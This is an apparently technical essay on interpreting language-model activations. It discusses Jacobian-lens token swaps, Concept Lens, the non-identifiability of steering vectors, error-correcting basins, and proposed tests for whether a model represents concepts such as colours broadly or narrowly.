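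To test whether a direction affects what the model says, the team wrote the activation as a weighted sum of two token directions plus a remainder, then swapped the two weights and left the remainder unchanged. For example, if the part along the two directions is $3v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{blue}}$, it becomes $v_{\text{red}} + 3v_{\text{blue}}$. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. The model chose "Soccer", but after a swap with "Rugby" it answered "Rugby". Across categories, 88% of swaps brought the swapped-in answer into the model's five most probable answers, although every such answer had started outside the top ten.

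This is strong evidence that the model's activations distinguish members of a category finely enough for an experimenter to exchange them. It doesn't show that the members lack a common part. In general, if the weights are $a$ and $b$, the swap adds

$$(a - b)(v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{red}})$$

to the activation. As with a red-minus-blue steering vector, whatever the two directions have in common cancels. Adding $v_{\text{red}}$ alone and measuring the logits of the other colours would reveal a common component.

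In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept's representation the token directions cover. They recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a positive combination of 16 token directions, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. Yet swapping along this combination brought the target into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector when all changes were scaled to the same size.

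The part of the representation that controls which word the model reports is thus about as broad as a single word, but most of the representation lies elsewhere and could be broader or narrower. The same result is a reason not to equate a concept with its word. The experimenters approximated each concept with a combination of 16 tokens, which worked less well than a single token's direction, possibly because much of the push went towards other words.

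### Why the lens finds words

Lens readings often contain several related words. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first at many layers, "lemon" sometimes came near the top, and "fruit" appeared at intermediate layers. When it silently counted the 40 characters in a line, "forty" appeared with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The ranked list would look the same whether the model represented several candidates at once or one number whose direction overlaps with those of its neighbours.

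A vocabulary-based tool finds word-sized units by construction. In the four-word model, the pure colour component is (2, 0, 0, 0), which favours no particular colour. Its dot products with the vectors for "red" and "blue" are both 4, so the tool returns "red" and "blue". A decomposition into token directions gives half of (2, 1, 0, 0) plus half of (2, −1, 0, 0), which adds up to the component exactly. The activation therefore appears to contain two fine units when it contains only one coarse unit. If the vocabulary also had a token for "colour" with a suitable direction, the tool could return that instead, but it has no direction for a group that lacks a name.

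Concepts that take several tokens to name are a related problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes a black hole without naming it. The Jacobian lens shows only "black", which could also belong to "black coffee". Adding or averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" does not help much, because the result would be the same for "hole black".

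Concept Lens first has the model complete promising first tokens into candidate phrases. It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. Subtracting the usual background from the activations during that fact gives a direction for the whole phrase.

To check these directions, the team took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each into two fragments, such as "air" and "port". The direction that Concept Lens rebuilt from the fragments was closest to the original word's direction in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using the first fragment's direction alone, or the average of both, gave at most 66.8%. The models therefore seem to assemble the same representation for a word however it is divided into tokens. The team had calibrated the method to match token directions, but not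 on these 500 words.

The directions separate most words from one another, which suggests that each stands for a narrow concept, but the result is less informative about closely related words. The average cosine between a rebuilt direction and the 499 wrong words was between −0.0096 and 0.0114, and nearly all of those words are presumably unrelated to the target. If five of them had a cosine of 0.5 with the rebuilt direction and the rest had a cosine of zero, the average would still be only 0.005. A list of colours or numbers would better test whether the directions for related words overlap.

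On 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens, averaged over the models. When the team added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. Much of the difficulty was therefore in proposing the right phrase rather than ranking it highly, since even a lens that handles phrases can find only the concepts on its list.

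The directions also depend on the method. With the R-lens, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the layers, Concept Lens reached 54.5% on the same prompts. The J++ lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopts that change, sorts activations into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians into a single map, using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary, and report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the other two. These improvements change a token's direction, but each token still has one direction per layer.

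### Describing a concept with a set of tokens

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, relax the rule that each concept corresponds to one token. They extended the Jacobian lens to models that process images as well as text, so that they could interpret a patch of a photograph using the model's vocabulary. Because a single token gave only a limited description of what the model had recognised, they described a concept such as a bicycle with a set of tokens, and found that this captured more of the information in the activations.

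They also replaced one concept with another inside the model and asked it questions that required several steps of reasoning. Using larger sets of directions generally changed the answers more. This supports the view that a concept is broader than its name, because changing only one word's direction left some of the concept in place.

Part of the effect may arise because more directions give the experimenter more ways to alter the activation, which could strengthen the intervention even if the extra words were unrelated. Comparing each set with an equally large set of unrelated tokens, at the same size of change, would separate this explanation from one based on meaning. A set can also be useful because of spelling. In the tokeniser of one model family studied, "bicycle" is a single token after a space but splits into "b" and "icycle" without one.

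### How the same model can look fine or coarse

Suppose a model represented the colours with two neurons. One has the output vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and fires at strength 2 on both "red" and "blue". The other has the output vector (0, 1, 0, 0) and fires at strength 1 on "red" and −1 on "blue". Together they produce the activation (2, 1, 0, 0) for "red" and (2, −1, 0, 0) for "blue".

An audit of the neurons would find one for colour in general and another with red at one pole and blue at the other, each with a single job. A sparse autoencoder with two units would tend to learn one for "red" and one for "blue", and a lens based on the four words would also show "red" and "blue". All three descriptions would be accurate, but only the audit would identify the broader colour neuron.

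The evidence that models represent narrow concepts comes mainly from swaps between members of a category, the reconstruction of individual words and the specialised neurons in larger image models. The evidence that they represent groups of related concepts comes from the related offshoots of neurons, the token sets of Huang and Wang, and the category components that Park and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues found. Both can be true of the same model, since a swap tests whether two members of a category can be told apart and a category component measures what they have in common.

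The Goodfire researchers and their critics are partly arguing about whether the meanings within a neuron are related and how many neurons a computation needs, rather than how broad a concept one neuron stands for. A neuron that stands for all colours would support Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but count against the view that each narrow concept has its own neuron.

A researcher could measure how broad a concept each unit stands for by taking the neurons, dictionary units and token directions that seem to stand for one colour and testing them all on the same twelve colour words. For each unit, the researcher would measure how strongly it fires on the other eleven colours relative to its own, and how much adding it raises the logits of those eleven relative to words outside the category. A unit that scored near zero on both would be fine-grained. A unit that fired only on "red"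 but raised the logits of all twelve colours would be narrow in its inputs and broad in its outputs, and a label based on the texts that activate it would miss its effect on the other colours.

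## What a shared direction does and does not prove

If a vector $v$ raises both "red" and "blue", it is tempting to conclude that the model groups the two colours. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding $v$ raises both "red" and "blue" relative to words outside the pair.
2. A vector with a reliable effect lies along something the model uses.
3. One direction corresponds to one unit in the model.
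4. Therefore "red" and "blue" share a unit.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but all of them are doubtful. The claim that one direction means one unit is the easiest to refute, because adding separate directions also produces a single direction.

### A broad concept or a sum of narrow ones

In the earlier four-word model, the vectors for "red" and "blue" add up to

$$(2, 1, 0, 0) + (2, -1, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0, 0) = 4\,(1, 0, 0, 0)$$

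and (1, 0, 0, 0) is the vector for colour in general. Adding the two narrow concepts together is therefore the same as adding four times the broad one. The model receives the same numbers either way, so its output is the same on every prompt. No experiment that only adds this vector can tell the two descriptions apart.

Measuring the effect on other colours sometimes distinguishes a sum of individual colour vectors from a pure colour vector. In the model with two warm and two cool colours, the vectors for "red" and "blue" add up to (4, 0, 1, 1), which raises those two words by 9 and "orange" and "green" by 7. The pure colour vector (4, 0, 0, 0) raises all four by 8, so uneven gains would show that the direction is a sum. But the vectors for all four colours add up to (8, 0, 0, 0), which is itself a pure colour vector. A difference of means over many colours has the same ambiguity.

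Adding vectors for unrelated concepts can also steer a model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, combined a vector for low wealth with one for female gender. The steered text was about poverty and used feminine wording, but this does not show that the model has one unit for both.

Their main experiment suggests a way to tell a unit from a mixture. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, measured how much rotation it took to substantially change the activations near the end of the network, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If a model's response depends only on the size of the rotation, $p$ is 2, and a mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs no more rotation than either direction alone. If $p$ is above 2, the mixture needs more. In six models, $p$ was about 2.3 for concept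 directions computed by difference of means and about 2 for random directions. The effect is small, since at 2.3 an even mixture needs only about 5% more rotation.

This test would not settle the question for "red" and "blue" in the four-word model, because their vectors overlap too much. The direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.89 with each. By the formula Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted, with $p$ at 2.3, a push along this direction has a stronger effect than a push along either word's vector, even if the two words are the only units. The researchers avoid this problem by first making each pair of directions perpendicular, but for two colours this would remove the common part the test is supposed to find.

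### Eight hundred ways to write code

Some evidence supports the premise that an effective vector lies along something the model uses. The creator of MELBO, a method that searches for vectors with large effects, pointed out that random vectors mostly do little. But a later experiment with MELBO shows that the direction of an effective vector may reveal little.

A researcher used MELBO to find a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher then trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16 as the first did. Each later vector was trained the same way and had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly Python. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can all be perpendicular to each other, and well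 over a third of that number made the model write code. Vectors for two other behaviours, writing like an alien and setting science problems, also had roughly 800 perpendicular counterparts each.

The model is unlikely to have 800 separate units for writing code. One proposed explanation is that it has a single true code direction $d$, and each of the vectors overlaps with it slightly. The squared cosines between $d$ and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors with equal overlap can each have a cosine of at most 0.035 with $d$. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.022.

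The later vectors were longer, which could compensate for a small overlap with $d$. The original had length 7, while the later ones needed a length of up to about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation 0.7 along $d$, and the original would move it equally far with a cosine of only 0.1. But if that movement were enough to produce the effect, a vector of length 0.7 pointing straight along $d$ would have worked just as well, and it would be odd for a search for powerful directions to miss it.

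Averaging the vectors gave further evidence against this explanation. If every vector contains a bit of $d$, averaging keeps that bit and shrinks the rest, so the average should steer at least as well as the individual vectors. But when steered with the average of the first 20, the model refused a request that it normally refuses and wrote no code. The average may have been too short. Twenty perpendicular vectors of length 20 have an average of length 4.5, and the individual vectors also stopped working when the researcher shortened them to 7. Averages scaled back up did produce code. This supports the idea that the vectors can be combined, but not the simple overlap explanation, which implies that the average should work without rescaling.

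A nonlinear explanation fits better. A reader of the experiment compared the activations at layer 16 and found that the perpendicular vectors led to nearly parallel results, while random vectors did not. The vectors were trained to do this, but they could do it only because the layers in between made it possible. A vector that raises "red" and "blue" could likewise be one of hundreds that lead to the same later state, in which case its direction has no special meaning.

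*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a more general argument. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits and $v_0$ is a vector with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so for small pushes, $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. The effect therefore cannot show which of the two the model represents. The argument is weaker in practice than it looks, because $J$ differs between prompts and $v_0$ would have to be invisible on all of them. The paper estimated the number of such directions from how activations vary, and concedes that it did not verify that these are the directions the Jacobian ignores.

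### Effects larger than the model's own

Training can also find a direction that has more influence than the model's ordinary activations do. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied activations from one run of a model into another. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, they copied in the final activation from a review of the opposite sentiment. Copying only the part along one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation.

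They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must have twice the whole's effect in the opposite direction. The trained direction had left out the part of the activation that opposed it. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from making the effect as large as possible to matching the effect of the whole activation.

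Inside the network, trained directions sometimes changed the answer at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. These experiments copied parts of activations rather than adding a fixed vector. But training a steering vector to make "red" as probable as possible also rewards ever larger effects, so it could find similar directions.

### Crossing a boundary

The argument also assumes that steering increases some quantity, such as how much an activation is about colour. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that steering instead moves the activation across a boundary.

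Researchers moved along circular paths through activation space and measured how quickly the activation a few layers later changed. It changed slowly near activations from real text and quickly between them. They call the slow regions basins, because the layers seem to pull nearby points together there. Artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones generally had no region of rapid change between them.

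English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin in Llama. Moving an English activation towards the average Chinese one switched the output to Chinese characters at about the point where it entered the Chinese basin. Based on this, the steering strength was chosen separately for each activation, so that the steered activation landed at the slowest point of that basin. On web text, the model then chose a Chinese token 77.9% of the time. A fixed strength gave 58.6% untuned and 74.8% tuned, so most of the gain came from choosing a better strength, and adapting it to each activation added only about three points. On Wikipedia text, adapting it added only one point. The improvement is consistent with basins but isn't strong evidence for them.

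If colours work this way, $v$ might move the activation into a region where the model is about to name a colour, and "red" and "blue" would rise together because both are plausible there. Such a region would still be a kind of grouping, but not a unit that $v$ increases. The two accounts predict different effects as steering strength grows. Crossing a boundary should leave the logits almost unchanged at first and then move them quickly, while increasing a quantity should move them from the start. Bigelow and colleagues found that the log-odds for personas shifted in proportion to strength, which fits the second account. Finlayson and colleagues tested languages and refusal, and expect very similar activations to behave in more complicated ways, so the basins may not apply to individual colours.

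### When the vector does not raise both answers

The direction $v$ may also raise both words only on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions and found that the vector moved about a third of the answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

The problem is worse with two answers. Suppose a vector raises "red" on two-thirds of prompts and "blue" on two-thirds. If the two effects are independent, both words rise on only about 44% of prompts. That share could be as low as 33% if the vector fails on different prompts for each word, or as high as 67% if it fails on the same ones. A researcher who has only the two averages cannot tell these cases apart, and only the 67% case would suggest that the two words depend on the same thing.

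Steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example were clearly separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the difference of means and the denominator is the total variance within the two sets of activations. Its correlation with steering success was 0.76. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the same ratio closely tracked how well $\mu$ matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that steering often fails because the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction. The evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge, and the artificial data assumed that such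 a direction exists. Braun's thesis instead blames unreliable steering on representations that a straight line approximates badly.

By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour. The two results may be compatible. A large separation does not help if the activations are also widely scattered, and Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the separation by the scatter. They also measured logits on multiple-choice questions, which may be easier to shift than free text.

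A third predictor is how closely a concept lines up with the output layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applied the unembedding vectors to activations in earlier layers and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest score across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. Concepts related to odd and even numbers, for example, scored close to zero and barely responded to steering.

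Successful steering doesn't by itself show that a model has a common representation, because the vectors that steer well tend to be aligned with the output layer, where similar unembedding vectors cause the scores of related words to rise together anyway. Nor does a failure to steer show that the model lacks one. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, steering had no effect, but a small nonlinear network could recover the right answer from the activation more than 70% of the time for all five groups of tasks.

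### The opposite argument

A vector that raises "red" and leaves "blue" unchanged does not prove that the model has a separate unit for each colour. In the four-word model, (1, 2, 0, 0) has this effect even if the model consists of one neuron for colour in general and another that separates red from blue, neither of which stands for red alone.

A selective vector exists whenever the unembedding vectors of two words point in different directions, as even random ones would. Grivas and colleagues found that almost any token can rank first. A space with thousands of dimensions contains many directions that could affect the output but the model may never use.

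*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that copying activations between runs can mislead, even though it seems safer because it uses only values that the model has produced. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for red and −1 for blue, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is always 0 in ordinary text, but a later layer would choose "blue" if it were negative. Copying either entry alone from a "blue" run into a "red" run doesn't change the answer. Copying the part along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the red activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which switches the answer to "blue". The copied direction controls the answer by activating a pathway that the model had not been using. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention that other researchers dispute whether this happened in the case the 2023 paper described, but the example shows that it can happen.

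Swaps with the Jacobian lens are better evidence than the existence of a selective vector, because they exchange weights measured in the model's own activation. They could still activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, researchers can copy in the whole activation from a run where the model chose the other answer. If the swap changes the output more than the copied activation does, part of the swap's effect comes from the method.

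### Tests that separate the explanations

Further tests can distinguish between three explanations of why adding $v$ raises "red" and "blue". In the table, we assume that separate units for colours would have no common part, and we use "green" as an example of a colour that was not used to make $v$.

| Test | One unit for colour | Separate units for red and blue, added together | A direction the model does not normally use |
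|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how far natural mentions lie along $v$ | Far for all colours | Far for red and blue, not for green | No further for colours than for other words |
| Remove $v$ from activations | All colours lose ground to other words | Only red and blue lose ground | Little change |
| Add $v$ in new tasks and languages | All colours rise | Red and blue rise, green does not | The grouping changes or disappears |

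If separate units share a part, as the vectors in the four-word model do, their sum contains that part, so "green" will respond as well. The first two explanations then differ only in degree, and both may correctly describe the model.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) classifies sparse autoencoder units by whether they mainly respond to the input or affect the output. A unit that makes the model say colour words might not activate when the model reads them, so a researcher running the test with natural mentions should also measure activations at positions where the model is about to name a colour.

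To remove $v$, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation $a$ that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. In the four-word model, the activation (2, 1, 0, 0) gives "red" a logit of 5, "blue" 3 and the numbers 0. Removing the colour direction leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), with logits of 1, −1 and 0. "Red" still beats "blue" by 2, but its lead over the numbers has fallen from 5 to 1. Comparing only the two colours would miss the damage completely.

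Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If many directions lead to the same result, as with the 800 vectors for code, removing one of them may change nothing even though the model uses it. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore more informative than no drop, provided that removing a random direction of similar importance lowers accuracy less.

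Swapping only the individual components tests whether the model uses the finer distinction when it reasons. A prompt could describe a ripe tomato without naming its colour, then ask what drivers should do at a traffic light of the same colour. The researcher would keep the common colour component and replace the individual component for red with the one for green. If the model reasons with individual colours, its answer should change from "stop" to "go". If later layers use only the general concept of colour, the answer should stay the same. If the swap affects only the choice of output word, the model may call the tomato green when asked for its colour but still answer "stop" to the traffic light question.

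Testing on new tasks and languages, including the French prompts suggested earlier as a control, shows whether the grouping depends on one kind of prompt. The researcher should also compare the vectors' effects, not just their directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors made from different sets of questions. Most had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but one did not align with any of the others and still worked on another set of questions. That vector came from a much earlier layer, which may explain the mismatch.
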